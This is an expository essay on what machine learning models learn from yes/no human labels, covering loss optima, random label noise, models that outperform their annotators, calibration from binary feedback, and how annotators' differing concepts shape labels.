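# What models can learn from yes/no human labels, and how annotators' concepts limit it

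## What a yes/no label tells a model

Supervised learning is machine learning in which a model learns from examples paired with answers. People supply many of those answers, often as a plain yes or no to a question such as whether a photo shows a tree, a comment is toxic, or a solution to a maths problem is correct. An annotator is a person who gives such answers for training, and a label is one annotator's recorded yes or no about one input.

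Developers usually collect labels to record some fact about the world, called the target property, such as whether a tree stood in front of the camera. But the model trains on annotators' clicks, and people also click yes for reasons other than the presence of a tree. How much the clicks differ from the fact determines which human mistakes the model inherits and whether it can become more accurate than its annotators.

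### From judgement to loss

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos that much of the computer vision of the 2010s relied on, is an example of how yes/no labels are collected. Its builders gathered candidate photos from the web and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the ones that showed a given kind of object. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to build a new test set. At least ten workers looked at each candidate, and the share who selected it was its "selection frequency". One version of the test set included only photos with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.

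The choice of cut-off matters a good deal. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photos, but Recht and colleagues could restore the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that the original ImageNet was filtered in a similar way, including only photos with a high selection frequency.

The annotator takes a second or two to look at the photo and click yes or no, and only the click goes into the dataset. They decide by applying their concept of the object, which is the rule or understanding they use to tell a yes from a no. This concept may be hazy, and it may differ between annotators.

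A neural network turns the photo into successive lists of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations for a given input is the network's representation of that input. The last layer reduces this representation to one number between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability of a yes. A loss function measures how far that number is from the label, and after each label the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss.

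Developers often start from a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of other data before it receives any yes/no labels. In an extreme case, the image experiments in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) kept the weights of a pretrained vision model, DINOv2, fixed and trained only a small two-layer classifier on top. In such a set-up, the labels determine only what the classifier extracts from the pretrained model's representation and do not change the representation itself.

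A representation can hold information that nobody asked the annotators about. This can include latent variables, which are underlying quantities that shape the input without appearing in it directly, such as a tree's age or the height of the sun when someone took the photo. To test whether a network's activations encode a latent variable, researchers train a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations for inputs where they already know the variable's value. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a method based on this idea and a way it can fail. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the probe's training photos, a probe for "basketball" may have learned to detect orange instead. He also argues that a successful probe isn't enough to show that a network represents a concept. Changing the relevant part of the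 network should also change the predictions that depend on the concept.

### Why the best output is the share of yes answers

Take a single input x and write p for P(yes | x), the share of annotators who would say yes to it. Let q be the model's output. The standard loss for yes/no labels, binary cross-entropy, equals −log q when the label is yes and −log(1 − q) when the label is no. Since a share p of the labels are yes, the average loss at this input is

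L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, finds the minimum by ordinary calculus. The derivative is

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q),

and it is zero only where q = p. The second derivative, p/q² + (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the curve has exactly one lowest point. Berzal's phrase for that point is the "true conditional probability", which invites a misreading. "True" here describes the probability of the label. Whether the label itself is correct does not enter into the derivation.

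Suppose 7 of 10 annotators say yes to a blurry photo of a tree, and that this share holds for annotators in general. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for 0.5, 0.765 for 0.9 and 1.389 for 0.99. The three no labels add much more loss as the output approaches 1. An output of 0.7 therefore has a lower loss than 0.99 even if the photo does show a tree, in which case 0.99 would be the better answer to the question the developers had in mind.

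The network computes an unbounded score and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 to get its output, q. Each yes label pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − q, and each no label pushes it down in proportion to q. At q = 0.7, the seven yes labels push the score up by 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and the three no labels push it down by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the output stays at 0.7.

The model therefore does not need to receive the 70% as a number. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that a single vote, drawn at random from the annotators' answers, gives the same expected loss as the full share. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photos in ten categories with many people's answers for each photo. One group of networks trained on the full shares, and another trained on one vote per photo, redrawn before every pass through the data. On held-out photos, cross-entropy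 against the annotators' shares (lower is better) was 0.510 for the first group and 0.505 for the second, a difference well within chance.

Taking a majority vote before training does change what the model learns. It turns 7 yeses out of 10 into a single yes, so p becomes 1 and the best output moves from 0.7 to 1. In the same experiment, networks trained on majority votes scored 0.728. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern on three datasets, one of photos and two of text. They measured KL divergence, which is how far the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. In the tree example, an output of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154. Training on the full spread of answers cut the divergence by 32% on average compared with training on majority votes. Accuracy barely changed on two datasets and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third.

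The derivation concerns one input with many labels, but most datasets have few labels per input, often just one, and the same weights are used for all inputs. If a photo has a single label, a network can approximate its share of yes labels only by pooling it with similar photos, and a large network can instead memorise the label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh saw something like this when they held each drawn vote fixed for 50 passes instead of redrawing it, and the cross-entropy worsened from 0.503 to 0.669. Freiesleben points out that standard learning theory doesn't guarantee that neural networks reach the best predictor, though in practice they come close in many settings where new inputs resemble the training data. A trained model's output is therefore an estimate of P(yes | x), the value that minimises the expected loss.

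### Three functions behind one label

The essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses trees to distinguish what people are trying to identify from how they identify it. A person who sees a trunk and leaves concludes that the object is a tree, and would conclude the same about a good enough fake. If they then scratched the bark and found plastic, they would take back their yes, so in some sense they were trying to identify real trees all along. An annotator who has only a photo can't check the bark.

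A set of labels might therefore represent any of three functions of the input. The first is the target property, which here is whether the photo contains a tree. The second is the annotator's concept applied without slips, meaning the answer their usual way of judging photos would give if they were never tired or careless. The third is P(yes | x), which describes what annotators actually answer, slips included. The table shows all three for four photos, using invented shares and assuming that all annotators use the same concept.

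| Photo | Target property | Annotator's concept, no slips | Share who answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living oak | yes | yes | 0.97 |
| Convincing plastic tree | no | yes | 0.96 |
| Plastic tree with a visible seam | no | no | 0.40 |
| Lamp post | no | no | 0.01 |

The second and third functions differ on the trunk with a moulding seam, because annotators know that real trunks have no such seams, but four in ten don't notice this one. The convincing fake has no visible flaw, so even the most careful annotator says yes.

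Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make a similar separation using tools from survey research, which treats an answer as a reading from an imperfect instrument. Their model has separate terms for the item's true label, an annotator's own stable interpretation of the item, and several kinds of error, including momentary lapses from fatigue or distraction. The dataset they analyse offers a rough way to estimate the second function, even though no one ever applies a concept without slips. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each choice. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations under blinded conditions. If an annotator rejected one of their own earlier judgements, Chew and colleagues could count it as an error by that annotator's own standard. The method is imperfect because people can also change their minds,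 but it needs no outside authority on the right answer.

The target property is also hard to define. The essay on human abstractions suggests thinking of "actually a tree" as the concept a person would reach after refining their idea of a tree by methods they endorse, such as studying biology, but concedes that this process might never settle. That makes little practical difference to whether plastic trees count as trees, but it matters much more for a word like "toxic".

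Of the three functions, only p appears in the average loss; the target property and the error-free concept do not. The formula contains only the label and the model's output for x, and averaging over annotators brings in p. Suppose a network detects a regularity in moulded leaves that is too subtle for people to notice, and correctly outputs 0.01 for "tree" on the photo of the convincing plastic tree. If 96% of annotators answer yes, its average loss on that photo is about 4.42, while a network that outputs 0.96 has a loss of 0.17. Training therefore pushes the first network's output towards 0.96, away from the right answer.

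If the training set contains no convincing fakes, this pressure disappears and no other takes its place. Freiesleben notes that the best predictor is defined only for inputs that can occur in the data. The three functions agree on living oaks and lamp posts, apart from slips, so a network that tracks real trees and one that tracks tree-like appearance can have the same loss. The labels don't determine what either network will output for a plastic tree. The essay on human abstractions expects networks to learn the foolable procedure, arguing that it predicts human answers better than the truth does.

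Developers can change the source of the labels. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, describes a network that received X-rays of arthritic knees. Radiologists had already graded these images for severity, but the researchers trained the network mainly to predict the pain that patients reported, using data from 2,877 people. A network trained mainly on the grades would have learned to estimate a radiologist's reading. Training on reported pain meant that the network could lower its loss by using features of the knee that radiologists don't grade.

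### Two senses of going beyond the annotators

A model can improve on its annotators by applying their concept with fewer mistakes. Four in ten annotators answer yes for the plastic tree with the visible seam. If a model outputs 0.40 for that tree and a rule turns anything under 0.5 into a no, the answer is always no, which is correct. The model and rule together are closer to the second function than the annotators are, and they need no concept of a tree beyond the annotators' own.

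A model can also draw distinctions that annotators cannot, such as telling convincing fake oak from real oak. To do this, the model would have to classify by the target property instead of the annotators' concept, and a majority vote would count its correct answer as an error, however many annotators voted.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies its title to any generative model that surpasses the experts who produced its data. Its example is a network that learned chess from game transcripts and sometimes played better than every player in them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides transcendence into types, including skill denoising, which is the removal of mistakes. In its simulation, 100 experts each knew the correct version of only a fifth of the facts in an invented world and made errors independently of the others. A language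 model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random according to its own probabilities, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert. The gain came from random errors averaging out, combined with always choosing the most probable answer.

In the same taxonomy, skill generalisation means answering questions that no single expert could answer, for instance by combining a fact that one expert knows with a fact that another knows. This is closer to drawing new distinctions, but it doesn't cover the plastic tree, because experts supplied each of the facts being combined, whereas no annotator supplies any part of the difference between the oak and a fake that fools them all.

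The two kinds of improvement also need different tests. Comparing the model with the annotators' own more careful second judgements can show whether it makes fewer mistakes. Checking for new distinctions requires outside evidence, such as a bark sample, because the same annotators will just answer yes again. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out more generally that, in software that supports human decisions, predicting a stand-in for the outcome very well doesn't show that a model predicts the outcome itself.

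A network can learn distinctions that people can't see if the labels record them. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that a pretrained network, further trained on photographs of the back of the eye, could predict the patient's sex, which ophthalmologists cannot do better than chance. The labels in that study were the patients' actual sex. If they had been ophthalmologists' guesses, P(yes | x) would have carried no usable information about sex, and the same network trained on the same photographs would have learned, at best, how ophthalmologists guess.

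## How random labelling errors average out

A model can be more accurate than its labels because it pools the labels of similar photos. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 similar photos of living oaks, with one label each, and annotators clicked no on 300 of them through haste or fatigue. If the model pools these labels, its best output for each photo is 0.7. A developer who counts anything above 0.5 as a yes then gets the right answer for all 1,000 photos, although only 700 of the labels were right.

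This works because the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer and not on anything else in the photo. Annotators may miss real trees more often than they see trees that aren't there, but if their errors are random, they miss an oak in fog no more often than an oak in sunshine. If they do miss trees more often in fog, the network can learn that pattern, and the errors don't cancel.

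### The noisy-label formula

Let t be the true chance of a yes for an input, meaning the share of yes cases among inputs that the network can't tell apart. Let a be the rate at which annotators label true yes cases no, and b the rate at which they label true no cases yes. A yes label can come about in two ways: the true answer is yes and the annotator gets it right, or the true answer is no and the annotator gets it wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

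P(yes label) = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b = (1 − a − b)t + b.

This is a straight line in t, and it slopes upwards when a + b is below 1. An input with a higher true chance of yes then also has a higher chance of a yes label, so a network that learned the label rates exactly would rank all inputs in the right order. When a + b = 1, the line is flat and the labels carry no information about the truth. When a + b is above 1, the line slopes downwards and the network would rank the inputs in reverse order.

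Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of photos that show a tree and 30% of photos that don't, so a = b = 0.3. The formula becomes 0.4t + 0.3. The rate of yes labels is then 0.7 for photos that certainly show a tree and 0.3 for photos that certainly don't. The usual cut-off of one half lies between these rates, so it still separates the two groups perfectly.

Suppose annotators are cautious and click yes only when a tree is obvious. They miss 60% of the trees (a = 0.6) but wrongly report a tree in only 5% of the other photos (b = 0.05). The formula is now 0.35t + 0.05, which gives 0.40 for certain trees and 0.05 for certain non-trees. Trees still rank above non-trees, but both values are below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so a model that has learned these label rates perfectly answers no to every photo. If 40% of the photos show trees, the model is correct on 60% of them, while the annotators' labels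 are correct on 73%.

Moving the cut-off to 0.225 fixes this. An input whose true chance of yes is one half has a label rate of 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.225, and this cut-off correctly classifies every input whose true answer is certain. Asking more annotators and taking a majority vote would make things worse. With 11 independent annotators per photo, the majority vote misses about 75% of the trees, and with 101 it misses about 98%, because each annotator has only a 40% chance of labelling a tree yes, so a yes majority becomes less likely as annotators are added.

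To find the right cut-off, a developer needs estimates of a and b, which could come from having annotators label some photos whose true answers the developer already knows. The model's outputs alone may not be enough. An output of 0.40 could mean that the photo certainly shows a tree and annotators miss 60% of trees, or that annotators make no mistakes and only 40% of photos like this one show a tree.

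### Why the best rule stays the best

The formula describes a network that has already learned the label rates. Learning theorists study whether a finite number of noisy labels is enough to find a good rule. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gave the classic answer for random classification noise, where both kinds of error have the same rate.

Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by appearance. During training, officers search every traveller, and the official sees the result. The officers sometimes miss a smuggler's contraband, or arrest an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in their luggage. Each result is wrong with the same probability r, which is below one half, independently of the others. The official has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the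 fewest results.

Take a rule that is wrong about a share e of travellers. It disagrees with a search result when the rule is wrong and the result is right, which has probability e(1 − r), or when the rule is right and the result is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)r. Its total disagreement rate is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e.

With r = 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the noisy labels, a rule with 5% true errors disagrees with 32%, and a rule with 20% true errors disagrees with 38%. Each rule's expected disagreement is 30% plus 40% of its true error rate, so the noise shrinks the gaps between rules but doesn't change their order. Diochnos (2026) points out in the survey chapter *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the least bad rule still has the lowest expected disagreement even if none of the candidates is fully correct.

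Random labelling errors increase the number of labels needed to tell a good rule from a bad one. In a limited sample, chance can make the bad rule look better. These chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as wide between the two rules' rates of agreement with the labels takes four times as many labels. If each label is wrong with probability r, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2r, and the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2r)². Compared with error-free labels, that is 6.25 times as many at an error rate of 0.3 and 100 times as many at 0.45.

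Diochnos proves that the following number of labels is enough:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²),

where N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the true error rate that the learner will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of ending up with something worse. For 1,000 rules, a 5% tolerance and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 9,800 labels when r is close to zero, 61,000 when r is 0.3 and 976,000 when r is 0.45. These numbers are sufficient, and fewer may do. Diochnos reports a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a bound of this tighter kind that also covers suitable infinite families of rules, and the squared cost of noise remains.

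The official doesn't need to know r in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of r, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of r. Angluin and Laird's procedure uses this, starting with an assumed upper limit of 1/4 for r. If no rule's disagreement rate is far enough below that limit, the procedure draws a larger sample and tries 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. This depends on the correct rule being among the candidates. If even the best candidate makes true errors, its disagreement rate reflects those errors as well as the annotators' mistakes, and the estimate of r is too high.

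Even with enough labels, finding the right rule can be hard. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally intractable, even for rules as simple as "yes if all of these features are present". Diochnos gives an easier case, where the answer depends only on how many features are present. The learner groups examples by that number and takes the majority label in each group, much as the network pools similar oaks. Neural networks don't search through every possible rule, so the theorem shows that noisy labels can contain enough information to identify the rule, but not that a given network will learn it.

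It also matters whether annotators make both kinds of error at the same rate. With the cautious annotators above and trees in 40% of the photos, the correct rule disagrees with 27% of the labels, while a rule that always answers no disagrees with only 19%, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements would select the useless one. Unequal error rates may change the order of the rules even though they preserve the ranking of photos.

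A similar problem arises when the error rate varies from item to item. Diochnos describes a model called Massart noise, in which the rate can vary but always stays below one half. Every departure from the correct rule then still adds to the expected disagreement with the labels, so the correct rule has the lowest. But when two imperfect rules are compared, the less accurate one can have the lower expected disagreement. If the rate exceeds one half on some items, an incorrect rule can even disagree with fewer labels than the correct rule does. In Angluin and Laird's example there are two items, and the true answer to both is yes. One makes up 10% of the data and is mislabelled 60% of the time; the other makes up 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that answers no only to the rarer item disagrees with 47.2%.

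### Digits with deliberately wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested in *Who Said What* how much more accurate a real network can be than its training labels. They used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits whose true labels are known, and trained a simple network on 50,000 of them. Before training, they replaced each label, with a set probability, by one of the nine wrong digits at random. They did this only once, so each image kept the same label throughout training and the network could average out the errors only across different images of the same digit.

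The best network misclassified 1.01% of the 10,000 test images when trained on correct labels. When Guan and colleagues made half the training labels wrong, its error rate rose to only 2.29%, and when they made 80% wrong, it rose to 8.23%.

That last result depends on having ten possible answers. An image of a 7 keeps its correct label 20% of the time, and the other 80% is spread evenly over nine digits, at about 8.9% each, so 7 is still the most common label. It would stop being the most common only when 90% of the labels were wrong, and Guan and colleagues found that the error rate rises sharply once the labels become extremely unreliable. With yes/no labels there is only one wrong answer, so if true yes and true no cases have the same error rate, the correct label stops being the most common when 50% of the labels are wrong. A network trained on yes/no labels that were 80% wrong would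 learn to give the opposite of the right answer.

Guan and colleagues also compared noisy labels with correct ones using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the true answer. A correct digit label carries about 2.3 units of information and a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries about 0.044, so 60,000 of the noisy labels should be as useful as about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave results similar to those from the 60,000 noisy ones.

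The same calculation works for yes/no labels. The table compares the result when yes and no cases are equally common with the growth factor from Angluin and Laird's analysis.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Growth factor, 1/(1 − 2r)² | Noisy labels worth one correct label, by mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 25 | 34 |
| 45% | 100 | 138 |

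The two methods measure slightly different things, but in both, the number of labels needed rises slowly at first as the error rate increases, then very steeply near 50%. Halving the error rate from 40% to 20% cuts that number by roughly 90%.

In their digit experiment, Guan and colleagues showed that a network can be more accurate than its labels "provided the teacher's errors are random". They generated the errors themselves, so they could ensure this. Human annotators are inconsistent, but their errors may not be random. In the eye photographs that Guan and colleagues also studied, a specialist who graded the same image twice gave the same grade only 70.7% of the time. Some of that inconsistency is probably random, but doctors may also be less consistent on borderline images, which would make the error rate vary from image to image.

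### Models that beat the experts they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a model could improve on experts by removing their inconsistency. The experts were 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each of the 861 patients had a profile of 11 scores and a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each one on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, which is finer than a yes/no label.

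For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to that psychologist's own ratings. The models never used the patients' diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the model's predictions correlated better with those diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did.

When Goldberg fitted each model to about a tenth of the profiles and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the model still did better in 72% of the comparisons. He also recounts an earlier experiment in which a person learned a complicated rule about the size, shape and colour of objects from repeated feedback. The person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, and a linear model of those answers correlated 0.89 with the correct ones, even though the experimenters had deliberately chosen a nonlinear rule.

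The improvement was frequent but small. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models. Goldberg's equation for the difference shows why:

gain = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C√(1 − Rₑ²)√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₛ is how closely a linear model can reproduce the psychologist's ratings (0.77 on average), and Rₑ is how closely a linear model can predict the real diagnoses (0.46). G is the correlation between those two models' predictions (0.68), and C measures any skill in the ratings that a linear model can't capture (0.08). The first term, about 0.07, is the accuracy gained by applying the psychologist's linear weighting with perfect consistency. The second, about 0.05, is the accuracy lost by discarding real skill that doesn't fit a weighted sum. The models were more accurate because the psychologists lost more through inconsistency than they gained from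 that extra skill.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one. The pooled ratings had a correlation of 0.35, and a linear model fitted to them had a slightly lower one, 0.33. Pooling had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to improve. Pooling takes a lot of work, though, because every psychologist has to rate every patient.

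Neither method corrects a mistaken belief that the psychologists share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgements will weight it wrongly too. His figures suggest that this can matter a lot. A linear model fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46 using the same 11 scores. That figure is slightly too high because he fitted and tested the model on the same patients, but the gap between 0.28 and 0.46 is still much larger than the 0.03 gained by modelling a typical psychologist.

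Later research supports Goldberg's main finding. *Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2013) summarises studies in which linear models of experts usually outperformed the experts themselves, even when the models gave every piece of information equal weight. Equal-weight models ignore how experts weigh information, so part of the advantage must come from combining relevant information the same way every time. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) discusses equal weights at length. It also describes Paul Meehl's 1954 review, which found that linear models predicted outcomes better than clinical intuition did. Researchers had fitted the models in Meehl's review to real outcomes, which gave them an advantage over Goldberg's models, which were fitted to experts' judgements.

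### Can yes/no labels teach confidence?

If a model can learn the right answer from many noisy labels, it should also be able to learn how often an answer is right. Nair and Sinaga (2025) dispute this in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Nair and Sinaga argue that a network can't learn confidence that is both calibrated and varied if its only feedback on each prediction is "correct" or "incorrect", because a correct answer given with 60% confidence gets the same feedback as one given with 90%.

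Nair and Sinaga's main argument comes from information theory. One yes/no signal carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Distinguishing eight equally likely confidence levels takes three bits. They conclude that the missing two bits are permanently lost.

The one-bit limit applies to each label separately. One toss of a bent coin is very little evidence of how often it lands heads, but 1,000 tosses usually fix the rate to within about three percentage points. Likewise, if a model is right on 60 of 100 inputs of one recognisable kind and on 90 of 100 inputs of another, the 200 signals distinguish 60% from 90% quite clearly. This works only if the network pools the signals by treating inputs of the same kind alike, which also averages out random errors.

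Nair and Sinaga also offer a proof that training makes all confidence values for correct predictions converge. The proof covers only the correct predictions, each of which pushes confidence towards 1, and omits the wrong predictions on similar inputs, which push it back down. As with the yes and no labels for the blurry tree, the pushes balance at the actual rate, which is 0.6 for inputs where the model is right 60% of the time and 0.9 where it is right 90% of the time. Another of Nair and Sinaga's own lemmas proves that average squared loss is lowest when confidence equals the true probability of being correct. Their convergence argument fits a network that memorises each training example separately, but memorising is a failure to pool similar examples and would not result from the labels being binary.

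Their experiments don't support an impossibility claim either. To pass, a network needs a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) below 0.1 and a standard deviation of confidence above 0.15. On their synthetic medical data, a network trained in the ordinary way on binary feedback passed both tests, with a calibration error of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.202. One such success is enough to refute a claim that training on binary feedback can never work.

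On three sets of images, none of the training methods tried passed both tests. One of these sets was MNIST, where the networks were more than 99% accurate. A perfectly calibrated model that is 99% accurate has an average confidence of 0.99. Because confidence must lie between 0 and 1, its standard deviation can then be at most about 0.10. A well-calibrated model would therefore fail the variety test on MNIST.

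On the other two sets, Nair and Sinaga got confidence that was both calibrated and varied by using temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's scores by a single number. They regard this as a correction after learning, not as learning. But developers choose that number by checking the network's predictions against ordinary labels on held-out data. If binary feedback lacked the information needed for calibration, it could not supply that information after training either. The experiments show instead that ordinary training often produces badly calibrated networks.

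A network that learns calibrated confidence from annotators' labels is calibrated to the labels, and random errors separate those from the truth. With annotators who get 30% of both kinds of case wrong, a perfectly calibrated output for a certain tree is 0.7. Inverting the noisy-label formula recovers the chance that the photo really shows a tree:

t = (P(yes label) − b) / (1 − a − b) = (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.

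For the cautious annotators, the same calculation turns an output of 0.40 into (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.35, which is also 1. Both corrections require knowing the error rates a and b, and assume that those rates are the same for every photo with the same true answer.

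## Whose concept a model learns when annotators disagree

The noisy-label formula treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake. But annotators also disagree because they mean different things by the same word, and then there may be no single true answer to measure their errors against. A network with one output still has to produce one number for each photo. Suppose several groups of annotators label photos like x, and group k supplies a share wₖ of the labels. The output with the lowest expected loss is then

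P(yes | x) = w₁P₁(yes | x) + w₂P₂(yes | x) + …,

where Pₖ(yes | x) is the share of yes answers within group k. This is a blend of the groups' concepts. The weights depend on how many labels each group supplies, so one annotator who labels 10,000 photos counts as much as 100 people who label 100 photos each.

### Why annotators give different answers

Suppose annotators answer "Is this a tree?" for photos of plants. Some of their disagreements are accidental, such as when someone clicks no on an oak but would click yes if asked again.

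Other disagreements come from different thresholds. Two annotators might rank plants by height in the same order, but one calls any plant above two metres tall and the other only those above five.

Annotators who mean different things by the same word disagree in ways that moving a threshold can't explain. Someone who thinks of a tree as any tall plant with leaves says yes to giant bamboo and no to a bonsai pine. Someone who thinks of a tree as a plant with a woody trunk gives the opposite answer to both.

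Annotators who share a concept can also interpret the question differently. One might click yes for a photo of an oak painted on a wall because it shows a tree, while another clicks no because she assumes the developers want living plants.

Having the same people label the same items again helps to separate inconsistency from stable differences between annotators. The eye specialists in Guan and colleagues' data matched their own earlier grades 70.7% of the time but each other's only 55.4% of the time. If inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, the two rates should be about equal. The gap suggests that the specialists also differed in stable ways, although a specialist who remembered an image would widen it too.

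### How much people's concepts differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about US politicians. Each person compared 36 pairs of other items with one target from the same domain, judging, for example, whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

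Marti and colleagues then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical model that allowed for the measured inconsistency and favoured fewer groups unless the answers justified more. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

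They also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% for individual words. These figures are hard to interpret because 33% can't be a simple rate of matching answers. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The grouping doesn't depend on these figures.

In a second experiment, a thousand people answered yes/no questions about whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician, such as "Is a finch smart?" When asked again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. The model found 6 to 11 groups for animals. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of this split may come from how people understand the word "graceful" rather than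 how they think of seals.

The experiments measured what people associate with an animal, and two people with different associations may still agree on which photos show a finch. Marti and colleagues cite a 1973 study by the linguist William Labov, who found that people drew the boundary between cups and bowls in different places and disagreed more about atypical examples. Differences between concepts probably affect yes/no labels most near such boundaries.

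Annotators may not notice these differences. Marti and colleagues asked people to guess how many others out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The average guess was about two thirds, and it hardly changed as actual agreement rose from almost zero to about 80%. An annotator with an unusual concept of a tree is therefore unlikely to warn the developers about it.

### Describing something and judging it

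The same person may also give different labels depending on why they are being asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's dog policy and a forum's comment policy. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

One group of annotators saw the features but not the rule, and answered yes or no to each feature. Balagopalan and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, counting a violation if the annotator had said yes to any of the three features. They call the results descriptive labels. Another group produced what they call normative labels. These annotators read the rule, answered yes or no to whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 items, with 20 annotators per item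 in each group.

Descriptive labels produced more violations than the other method did under all four rules. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. If people judged violations by checking for the features, the two methods should have given the same results.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of all meals and 63% of the meals that annotators found contentious, but for only 3.5% of comments. They counted a difference as significant if its p-value was 0.05 or less, so chance alone could produce up to 5%. The evidence on comments therefore comes from the average, not from individual items.

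Asking three questions instead of one might explain part of the gap. If an annotator wrongly says yes to each feature 10% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But annotators who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. This suggests that they judged the features differently, although those who had already answered "no violation" had little reason to select any.

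Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. On average, this group's labels still differed from the normative ones.

One explanation they suggest is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a yes might harm someone. Suppose an annotator thinks that a meal has high sugar content with probability s. If a wrong yes has cost F and a wrong no has cost M, a yes has the lower expected cost when (1 − s)F < sM, which means

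s > F / (F + M).

If a wrong accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, an annotator who is 60% sure of a violation says yes. If a wrong accusation is twice as bad, she has to be at least two thirds sure, so she says no, even though her concept of high sugar content and her view of the meal haven't changed. The experiment didn't measure how bad annotators considered each error, so this remains a hypothesis.

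Balagopalan and colleagues trained some networks on descriptive labels and others on normative labels, then tested them all on new items with normative labels. The networks trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and flagged more items that people had judged not to break the rules. The average loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching a small language model to normative labels raised its accuracy by 5.54%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on descriptive labels raised accuracy by 2.12%.

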